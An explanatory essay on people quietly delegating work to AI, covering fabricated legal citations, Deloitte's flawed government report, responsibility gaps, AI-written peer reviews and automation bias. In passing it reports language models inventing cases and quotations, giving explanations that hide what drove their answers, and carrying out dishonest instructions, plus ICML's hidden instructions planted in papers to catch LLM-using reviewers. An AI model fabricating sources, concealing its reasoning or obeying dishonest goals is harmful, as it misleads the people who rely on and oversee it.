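That seems right, because an author has always been both the person who found the result and the person who will answer questions about it and correct it, and AI separates these roles. When a model finds a proof from a one-line prompt, naming the human who typed the prompt gives that person credit for something they hardly did. Naming the model describes the discovery more accurately but leaves readers with nobody to hold responsible. Which name a mathematician wants on the paper will depend on whether they care more about accurate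 credit or responsibility. Disclosure can partly satisfy both concerns, since a human can sign the paper and say what the model did.

Etingof and Gerovitch would rather make the dispute matter less. They want mathematics to move away from what they call an "ownership culture", in which careers depend on who published a result first. Departments would judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examination than by papers alone. This would also reduce the temptation to hide AI use, because a paper would be worth less to someone who couldn't explain it. They respect mathematicians who choose to work without AI, and so treat the do-it-yourself rule as a personal choice that need not be imposed on others.

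### Which rules gave way?

Among British students, the do-it-yourself rule has collapsed only where it was weakest. Most approved of using AI to explain a concept before most had tried it. More students now submit unedited AI text, and more consider it acceptable, but five in six still don't call it acceptable. The rise from 53% to 94% alone would wrongly suggest that the rule had disappeared.

How fast written rules against delegating work to AI changed has depended more on why an institution adopted them. *Science* dropped its ban on AI text within a year, and JPMorgan relaxed its rule once it had a tool it trusted. Better AI did not resolve the concerns of software projects worried about copyright, and some of them adopted bans long after *Science* had dropped its own.

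Disclosure rules have spread on paper since 2023, but mathematics is the clearest case of authors following them in large numbers. Mathematicians can admit to using AI and still have a proof that anyone can check. Mathematics is therefore a doubtful guide to what students or consultants would do under a similar rule, because admitting AI use can cast doubt on what they are supposed to supply.

*Science*, Fedora and the Leiden Declaration all kept the responsibility rule while accepting AI help. It is the easiest of the three rules to keep in writing, because it doesn't require anyone to stop using AI or admit to it, and it has no consequences for the person who signs until somebody finds a mistake.

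## Who answers for work that was quietly handed to AI?

The simplest answer is that whoever signs the work answers for it, however they produced it. This helps when people hide their AI use, because nobody has to uncover it before holding someone responsible. Courts have tested the idea many times, because lawyers keep filing briefs that cite cases a language model made up.

### Invented cases in court

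A lawyer who signs a brief in an American federal court certifies, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind her arguments. The judge can look up any case she cites. If a case doesn't exist, she either invented it or didn't check, and she has broken the rule whether it came from ChatGPT, an assistant or her own memory.

Courts often never learn which AI tool produced the fabricated material in a case. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material AI had made up. In October 2026, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 466 listed the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

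In a recent Ohio case, a lawyer disclosed that she had used AI only when a judge asked. In April 2025 the city of Cleveland asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit, and the opposing lawyer, Arleesha Wilson, filed a brief against dismissal. About two weeks later, the city told the court that four of the cases in her brief didn't exist. The court couldn't find them either, and gave Wilson until September to supply copies or explain why she couldn't. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four. At a hearing she offered three other cases, with slightly different names or from different courts and years. The judge then asked whether she had used AI to draft the brief. She said yes, and admitted that she couldn't find the cases.

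By then her answer about AI hardly mattered, because the court had asked for four documents and she didn't have them. The court found that she had also misrepresented seven real cases and ordered her to pay $7,500, but it declined to hold her client in contempt. By March 2026 she had paid none of the $7,500. On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely. Four fake cases alone might not have led to an indefinite suspension, but it also covered her work for other clients, including a couple who had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her.

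Judges care a lot about how a lawyer responds once someone spots the problem. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made invented citations famous, two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000. They had first stood by the fake cases and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that her penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. Another appeals court suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months, and said it might have imposed a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their AI use when they first corrected the brief.

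In effect, these courts require disclosure only once the lawyer learns of an error. A lawyer who secretly has AI write her brief may never have to tell anyone if the citations are all real and accurate.

### Do the sanctions deter anyone?

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) admitted having naively assumed that publicity about the 2023 case would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Charlotin's database held 129 cases in the spring of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. It held 1,455 on May 17, 2026 and 2,184 on October 10, an increase of about five a day. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and reached 361 for 2026 by early October. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted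 100 confirmed and suspected cases by October 28, up from 76 on September 3.

None of these counts is a rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI without getting caught or without making a mistake. Sanctions could have made the average lawyer more careful while growing AI use still pushed the total up. But for growth in use alone to explain the jump in 2025, lawyers would have had to use AI about fifteen times as much as in 2024, so judges and opponents were probably also looking harder. The figures do show that a few well-publicized punishments did not end the problem.

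The penalties may also be too small to change a busy lawyer's habits. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an unchecked brief has a 2% chance of containing an invented case that the court notices. A $3,000 penalty then costs the lawyer an average of $60 per brief. At $300 an hour, that is 12 minutes of her time, which is not enough to check a brief. This calculation leaves out embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of suspension, which are surely worse than the fine for most lawyers. But a lawyer who has filed 20 unchecked briefs without trouble may not be thinking about those either.

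Professional discipline doesn't apply to most of the people in the database. In 885 of the 1,492 American entries, the person who relied on invented material was representing themselves and had no law license. Some lawyers don't check even after they get caught. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* (June 2026) describes a legal team that cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief with more of them.

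### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. DEWR agreed that Deloitte could use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyze the system's code. Deloitte explained in a letter, which the Department of Finance later released, that shortly before delivering its reports its team had also used AI outside that agreement, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations.

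Readers rely on footnotes to show that evidence for a claim exists, though preparing them may have seemed like clerical work. The report cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote. It also cited an article by Terry Carney under a false title to support a point about the system's design. According to the journalist who raised the errors with DEWR, the real article argued against imposing excessive conditions. The court summary also contained errors, including, Paoli (2025) reported, a made-up quotation from a judgment.

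The letters that DEWR released show how slowly the cause came out.

| Date in 2025 | What Deloitte disclosed |
|---|---|
| July 4 | The final report doesn't mention generative AI |
| August 22 | A journalist asks about the references; Deloitte apologizes to DEWR for the errors but, according to DEWR, doesn't attribute them to AI |
| September 2 | Deloitte tells the Department of Finance that AI produced errors in the citations, and says it has told DEWR the cause |
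| September 26 | The corrected report adds the AI use that DEWR had approved; Deloitte's cover letter lists no other AI use |
| October 14 | Deloitte's chief executive apologizes and takes responsibility for a failure to follow review procedures |

On September 8, the DEWR official Tania Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was the cause. She asked the firm to correct its letter to the Department of Finance and to repay its final instalment of A$97,587. Deloitte later admitted that DEWR had not known, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*.

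Deloitte's account of its checking also changed. In the September letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte said that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. In the October apology, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both may be true, but the September letter describes an honest mistake rather than a failure to follow procedure.

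Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of its fee, as CFO Dive confirmed. The government paid the rest, for a report that needed correcting again months later: DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) replaced the September version in February 2026. Deloitte also risked losing future work, because by December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing the firm's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The partner in charge of the report was reportedly retiring from the firm, according to Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025). It is unclear from these sources whether that partner knew how the team had prepared the footnotes.

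Deloitte and DEWR both said the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations. Christopher Rudge, the academic who first exposed the fake sources, was not convinced. The new version replaced invented references with several new ones, and Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report* quotes his inference that the original claims had never rested on any particular source. In December 2025, a federal court in Oregon took a similar view of a brief whose lawyers had deleted their fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supported. The court called this a coverup.

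Deloitte had a comparable problem in 2026 with a report in which it did disclose using AI to help gather research, summarize information and proofread. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the report, a A$166,000 study of a possible merger of three universities in Western Australia. It cited sources that don't exist, and Guardian Australia found that it gave the total of two costs as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. Disclosing the use of AI evidently didn't make Deloitte check its work. The state government was seeking a refund.

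### What secrecy takes away

Someone answered, at least in part, for the Ohio brief and the Australian report. But Bovens's definition of accountability also requires the person to explain and justify what they did, and someone who secretly delegated the thinking to AI may be unable to do that.

Imagine a policy analyst who has AI write a report recommending that a city close one of its two bus depots. The mayor asks why the report rejected the cheaper plan of closing the other one. If the analyst had done the work, she could say which figures she compared and when she changed her mind. Since she didn't, she has to make up a plausible reason on the spot. Asking the model may not help. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. This pushed the models toward A on new questions, but their explanations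 almost never mentioned the pattern.

Investigators also lose evidence. DEWR hosted the AI tool it had approved, so it would have known where to look for records. It had no access to the tools Deloitte used for the citations and had to rely on what Deloitte told it. When an employee uses a chatbot on a personal account, the person under suspicion may hold the only record and can delete it.

When the use of AI is undisclosed, the reader also loses a reason to check more carefully. Suppose one in ten of a report's references is fake. An official who looks up 20 at random, which could be done in an afternoon, has an 88% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.9^20). Few officials would do this for a report from an expensive consultancy, but some might if they knew AI had filled in the footnotes. They could then send the report back before anyone relied on it.

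### Can there be nobody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines could do harm for which nobody is responsible. He started from the common view that we can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine usually can. But a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle. It would then be unfair to blame either, and the machine isn't the kind of thing we can blame. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

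A common reply is that the person who chose to delegate remains responsible. If a driver falls asleep and crashes, we blame her for setting out exhausted, even though she had no control over the car by then. A lawyer can foresee that a model may invent a case, even if she can't predict which one, and she can look up the citations before filing. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argues that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on the arrangements people make, not simply on how complex the technology is. Rule 11 is one such arrangement, because it makes the lawyer responsible for checking even if she couldn't have predicted what she would find.

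This reply seems right for most undisclosed AI use, since people who hide something usually know they are doing it. It is less convincing when the person who signs never chose to delegate. A partner may sign a report without knowing that a junior colleague had AI write half of it. Someone can even rely on AI by accident. In November 2026, judges criticized the explanation a senior English prosecutor gave for citing an imaginary case. According to an extract quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. In both examples we can still blame the signer for not checking, but not for deciding to hand the work to AI.

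The reply also weakens when no reasonable check would have found the mistake. An economist might read and test AI-written code for an analysis before publishing, and someone might still find a subtle flaw two years later. Blaming her would be harsh, but she should explain what happened and correct the paper. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate blame from the ability to explain one's conduct, and argue that AI can undermine one without the other. People who hide their delegation can usually still be blamed. The analyst with the bus depots is plainly at fault, but she can't tell the mayor why the report recommended one depot over the other.

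In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failures despite having little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the systems' design had left the operators poorly placed to understand what was happening.

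A signature can create a moral crumple zone if the person who signs has no real chance to check the work. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case close to this. Three lawyers put their names to a brief that cited invented authorities. The local counsel said he had received it at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. The judge found that all three had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. That seems a sensible way to keep the signature meaningful while recognizing that the lawyers did not all have the same control.

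Secrecy makes it harder to assign blame fairly. Suppose a manager expects 30 market reports a week from an analyst who can properly write only 10, and never asks how she does it. The analyst uses AI and says nothing. When a client finds an invented statistic, the manager can truthfully say that he never approved AI, and the analyst looks like a lone rule-breaker. Had she told him earlier, he would have had to lower the quota or accept part of the blame. People with power can also shift blame to a subordinate. A Colorado lawyer who discovered fake cases in his own filing in 2023 falsely blamed a legal intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, though the court put most of the suspension on hold.

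### Does delegation make dishonesty easier?

So far we have mostly assumed that people delegate to save effort and that the errors are accidents. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegation also makes people more willing to cheat. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and higher reports earned them more money. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them and instructed it in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". They could choose the machine's training data, which came from people who had been honest or had cheated to varying degrees. Or they could set its goal on a scale from maximizing accuracy to maximizing profit.

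| How the participant did the task | Share who stayed honest (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | 75% |
| Chose the machine's training data | 50% |
| Set a goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

People cheated most when they could get the machine to lie without spelling out the lie. A participant who writes "if 2, report 6" has to notice the falsehood, while one who moves a dial toward profit can think of it as an ordinary business preference. Some participants may not have understood the dial as a request to lie, which would make them less dishonest than the figures suggest but their reports no more accurate. Neutralization theory would predict a similar pattern, since vague instructions make it easier to deny responsibility.

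The pattern held whether participants had to delegate or chose to. Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in plain language, some for language models and some for other people. Participants didn't consistently ask for more cheating from the models than from people, but the models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Telling the models specifically not to misreport reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently, but the finding about people should last longer because it depends on how they give instructions, and most people give a chatbot a goal rather than a list of rules.

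The stakes were small, though, and participants risked no punishment and signed nothing in their own names. A consultant who tells a chatbot to "make the savings look convincing" may get a misleading table she never explicitly asked for. If she knows a client could question her about every number in it, she may word the request more carefully or check the table. The experiment doesn't show how much difference such accountability would make.

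Köbis and colleagues measured what people asked for, not whether they felt less responsible. Other experiments give mixed evidence on this. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) had people either share money with a stranger or hire another participant to decide how much to share. The strangers received much less when hired agents decided, and often close to nothing, so delegation helped people act selfishly even when no machine was involved. But *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) had people make a similar decision jointly with either another person or a computer, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt.

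Delegating to AI may change other people's judgments more than the delegator's own feelings. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found that decision-makers escaped blame more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. If they are right, an employee whose hidden AI use is discovered has a reason to blame the software for a mistake, whether or not she believes it excuses her.

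*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to everyday AI writing. Participants used AI to write short texts such as postcards. They often didn't feel that the AI-generated text was theirs, but most didn't credit the AI when they published it. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. Feeling that you own a text is different from feeling responsible for its mistakes, and a mistake in a postcard is unlikely to do much harm. Still, these results mean that a person's name on a text is weak evidence that they feel any attachment to what it says.

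### Where a signature works

A signature protects well when outsiders can show that something is wrong and trace it to the person who signed. An invented court case meets both conditions, as does a sum that comes to A$659 million instead of A$399 million. It also helps if someone has a reason to check. A lawyer's opponent is paid to find faults in her brief, and the city of Cleveland reported the fake cases within about two weeks. Deloitte's client had no such opponent, and an academic and a journalist raised the first questions seven weeks after the date on the report.

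Errors are harder to catch when finding them takes some interpretation. Someone had to read seven real cases and compare them with the Ohio brief to find that it had misrepresented them. A court can do this because it has experts on both sides and a judge whose job is to decide who is right. A client that hired a consultant for expertise it lacks would struggle to do the same.

When quality is a matter of judgment, a signature protects the reader much less. Suppose that one consultant spends three months deciding which universities should merge, and another gets the same recommendation from a chatbot in a minute. Both sign their reports. If the merger goes badly, both can say that reasonable experts would have advised it, and they may be right. Nobody can show that the second consultant would have given better advice if she had thought about it, so no error can be traced to her. Similarly,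 a student who submits an accurate AI-written essay defeats the purpose of the assignment, but the teacher has no error to penalize.

If people answer only for errors that others can prove, they will learn to avoid only those errors. A consultant who has read about Deloitte may check every reference and total but still leave the recommendations to the AI.

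## What happens when the people who check the work also use AI?

A client who can't judge a consultant's report can pay a second expert to review it. If that expert secretly asks a chatbot whether the report is sound and passes on the answer, the client has paid for a check that no person made. This might be worse than no review, because the client would notice a missing review and follow up, but has no reason to question one that arrives.

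Suppose a careful human reviewer misses 40% of the serious errors in a paper and a chatbot misses 30%, independently of each other. A journal that screens papers with the chatbot and then sends them to the reviewer should miss 12% (0.4 × 0.3). If the reviewer secretly copies the chatbot's answer, the journal misses 30% and still counts two checks. The copied review is worth even less if the author used the same chatbot to look for mistakes before submitting, because the author will have fixed the errors the chatbot could find, leaving mostly those it can't.

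### Peer reviewers

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can run AI detectors on them. Pangram, which makes the detector used in the newspaper study, classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. It used reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT, as a control. Pangram has a commercial interest in such findings, but *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), which used its own detector, also found that AI-generated reviews were becoming more common at ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications*.

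These figures don't show how many reviewers broke a rule, since ICLR let them use LLMs if they disclosed it. ICLR responded that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed LLM use and was penalizing reviewers and authors who violated its policies.

ICML's 2026 conference offers clearer evidence because many of its reviewers had agreed not to use LLMs at all. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) describes how the organizers caught 398 of them breaking that agreement. Each paper under the ban contained hidden instructions for any LLM that read it to include two phrases in the review, chosen at random from about 170,000. If a review contained both, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to an LLM. The organizers estimated the chance of even one false match among roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000, and they checked each flagged review by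 hand.

Such a trap catches few innocent people but misses anyone who rewrites the LLM's answer or uses a model that ignores the hidden text. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, even though it excluded those already caught. If the respondents were typical, about 2,500 reviewers broke the ban, roughly six times the 398 whose papers ICML rejected. Pangram's detector classified only 52% of sampled reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. Some of the rest may reflect detector errors or the grammar checkers ICML allowed.

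According to *AI's Latest Casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ICML deleted all of a reviewer's reports if it found that an LLM had generated more than half of them. Area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, also use AI. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 had used an LLM for their duties, and ICML had given them no specific guidance on doing so. Nearly half of those who described their use had the LLM combine the reviewers' opinions. An author could therefore receive an AI summary of AI-written reviews, while ICML's records would list several human reviewers and a human chair.

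It isn't clear how much reviewers' use of AI changes which papers are accepted. ICML took papers whose authors had allowed LLM use in review and randomly moved 1,686 of them to a policy that banned it. It accepted 27.0% of the papers it moved and 26.5% of those it didn't, and the average scores were almost identical. But the policies changed reviewers' behavior less than their wording suggests. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, the AI-text detector Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy.

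The experiment could have missed a real effect of delegation on review scores. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that fully AI-generated ICLR reviews gave papers an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human reviews. If delegating a review adds 0.3 points to its score, a difference of 13 percentage points in delegation would move the average by about 0.04, well within the experiment's margin of error of 0.07. Delegation could also change which papers get accepted without changing the average score.

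### Judges

In 2025, two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI. The orders misquoted state law, referred to people who weren't in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. FedScoop reports that both drafts went onto the public record before anyone had reviewed them.

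A judge's review is supposed to catch a clerk's mistakes, and readers of an order assume the judge has reviewed it. In these two cases, the lawyers noticed the errors. They had good reason to read closely, and a false quotation is easy to recognize. They would have had more trouble spotting an order in which AI had weighed real evidence badly, because it would look like an ordinary decision they disagreed with.

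Particle News' *Federal Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error-Filled Orders, Pledge New Safeguards* reports that the two judges adopted different safeguards. Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT against chambers policy and without telling anyone. He put the ban in writing and added several levels of review. Wingate, whose law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity, now requires a second person to review each draft independently, with printed copies of every cited case attached. Wingate's rule should catch invented cases whether or not the clerk admits to using AI.

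Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that the office that administers the federal courts issued its first AI guidance in late July 2025. The interim guidance allows judges to use AI and, according to The Washington Times (2025), calls on courts to review AI-generated content. The office also told the Senate that judges are accountable for all the work they do with AI. That restates the responsibility rule, but Wingate and Neals were already responsible for their orders when they neglected to review them.

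### People paid for their own answers

Researchers and AI companies often hire people online to label data or answer surveys. A 2023 study estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform had used an LLM to summarize a text. The estimate covers one task on one platform, and later measurements vary widely.

In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged participants who admitted using AI, or who did things like copying a question and pasting in text from elsewhere. On Prolific, a platform popular with academics, they flagged 8% of participants, none of whom admitted using AI. On Mechanical Turk, they flagged 84%. Each group had only about 50 people, but the difference between the platforms is far too large to be chance.

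One survey question was "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" Sixteen of the 46 flagged participants chose a scientist, compared with one of the 153 others. The others more often chose a relative or friend. The flagged participants also said they were more comfortable than the others with drones filming them in private places such as bedrooms. They may have been clicking at random on the multiple-choice questions, but a researcher who kept their answers would still have underestimated how much people value their privacy.

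Researchers often don't know what to do with such answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, and 44 of them had noticed LLM use in their data. Just over half of these excluded the suspect answers, but six kept them without any special treatment. (Nine of the 155 people who completed this survey, some of whom had never collected such data, said that they had answered parts of it with AI.)

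When the people hired to test an AI model secretly use it, its developers are partly comparing the model with itself. Suppose a model's labels match those of unaided people 70% of the time, and 40% of the testers copy its labels. The measured agreement will rise to 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 100%, or 82%, because the copied labels always match the model's.

AI suggestions can sway people's judgments even when they don't copy on purpose. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community conversations, such as distrust of vaccines. Some of them saw labels suggested by an LLM. Without suggestions, the labels chosen by most annotators overlapped 40% with GPT-4's. With GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%. When the researchers treated the assisted labels as the right answers, instead of the unassisted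 ones, GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1, although its own labels hadn't changed.

Companies also use human judgments to train models. As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains, people rank a model's possible answers, and the company trains a second model to predict those rankings and score new answers. The first model then learns to produce answers that score well. If the people secretly get the rankings from a chatbot, the company trains its model on the chatbot's judgments instead of theirs. Some companies use AI rankings deliberately because they are cheap, but a company that paid for human rankings may not know to check for the chatbot's biases.

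Ordinary quality checks may not reveal the problem. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted some of the preference labels used to train such scoring models. When between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, the training signal had fallen by half, but a standard measure of accuracy had hardly changed. In another experiment, Wu secretly swapped people's choices for the opposite ones, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. An annotator's later confirmation of a label would therefore be poor evidence that the judgment was their own.

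### Code reviewers

On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, programmers propose changes to a project through pull requests, which others can review before accepting them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects. Sixty-one percent had no recorded review, and another 23% had reviews only from AI. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

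In projects that received pull requests from both AI and humans, people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. People therefore don't seem to have checked code less because AI wrote it. Many of these projects apparently did little visible human review of any code, though some maintainers may have read and approved it without leaving a comment.

On AI-written code, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 2% on human-written code. A manager who counted every human comment as oversight would include these instructions. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues classified as human review include some as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

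Code changes aren't necessarily approved more easily when only AI reviews them. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The AI reviewers may have been stricter, but they also made many useless comments, and projects may leave AI to review changes that nobody cares about.

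People sometimes work harder when reviewing AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. But a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, found that only 48% of developers always verify AI-generated code before committing it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), many programmers said they were receiving large amounts of code that looked clean and professional, which made them less careful and led them to skim. These accounts are opinions rather than measurements, but they help explain how a conscientious reviewer could approve code unread.

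### Automation bias

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect people who are trying to do the job properly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Some of the scans may have been hard to read anyway, but wrong suggestions still misled experienced radiologists.

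Training people to evaluate AI output doesn't reliably prevent its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from an LLM. Doctors whose advice contained no planted errors scored about 85%, while those who received planted errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%. The drop was presumably about twice as large on those three cases, since the advice on the rest was still good.

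People may also not realize how much AI has influenced them. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators mostly felt more confident in their answers when they saw AI suggestions, and they worked no faster than the unassisted group. A supervisor who checked how long they took or asked how sure they were would have found nothing wrong. It is therefore hard to interpret the finding that 84% of ICML reviewers who used LLMs said they had checked the output very or extremely carefully.

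### What the law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, grading students and helping judges interpret the law. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions,
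- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- ignore, override or reverse that output,
- stop the system.

Article 26 adds that organizations using such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These requirements are not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

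Article 14 requires more than a signature, but it requires only that people be able to oversee the system. It can't guarantee that they do. The doctors in Qazi's study had learned about AI's weaknesses and could ignore its advice, yet the bad advice still misled them. Article 14 also has no specific rule for overseers who use a second AI system. A recruiter might paste an AI ranking of applicants into a chatbot, ask whether it looks fair and click "approve". The company's records would show that a trained employee with the power to reject the ranking had approved it.

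Ben Green made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared the oversight required by 41 policies on government algorithms with research on what people can do, and concluded that people mostly can't provide it. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they sometimes override it when it is right. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt. It also lets the agency blame the employee who failed to correct the system, much as operators are blamed in a moral crumple zone.

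Suppose a welfare office wants to use an algorithm that wrongly stops one payment in ten. The public would probably object if the algorithm made the decisions alone. If the office promises that an official will review every decision, the plan sounds reasonable, even if the official then approves almost all the mistakes. Before the office could rely on its officials as a safeguard, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that they can catch such errors.

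Green's argument is strongest where nobody has tested the overseers. It is weaker as a general case against human oversight, because an official who catches even a third of the wrongful decisions still spares many people from losing their payments. The official does harm only if the promise of review leads the public to accept a system it should have rejected.

### The case for checking with AI

People often check work poorly without AI, too. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper, while GPT-4 could find some such flaws. In the journal example, the reviewer who copied the chatbot deceived the journal, but she also gave it a better review of that paper than she would have written on her own, missing 30% of the errors instead of 40%.

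Over-reliance on AI can therefore still leave people better off if the AI is good enough. Take the least experienced radiologists, who were right 80% of the time with good advice and 20% with bad. If the advice is right with probability *p*, their overall accuracy is

0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*).

Suppose the people reading the scans would be right 70% of the time without advice. The advice would help them if it were right more than 83% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would get 77% of the scans right, even though they would accept most of the bad advice.

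Breast screening provides strong real-world evidence that AI can help people who check work. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists read each scan in one group, as usual. In the other group, AI chose whether each scan needed one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 without it. The AI-supported group had a similar rate of false alarms and required 44% less reading work. A radiologist still read the scans, and the organizers knew exactly what the AI did.

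AI can also help reviewers. Before ICLR's 2025 conference, an AI system gave reviewers feedback on drafts of their reviews, and 27% of the recipients revised them. Independent readers who didn't know which reviews had changed found the revised ones more informative. In 2026, AAAI, another large AI conference, provided clearly labeled AI reviews alongside human ones. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), participants rated the AI reviews well on technical points but saw them as a complement to human reviews rather than a substitute.

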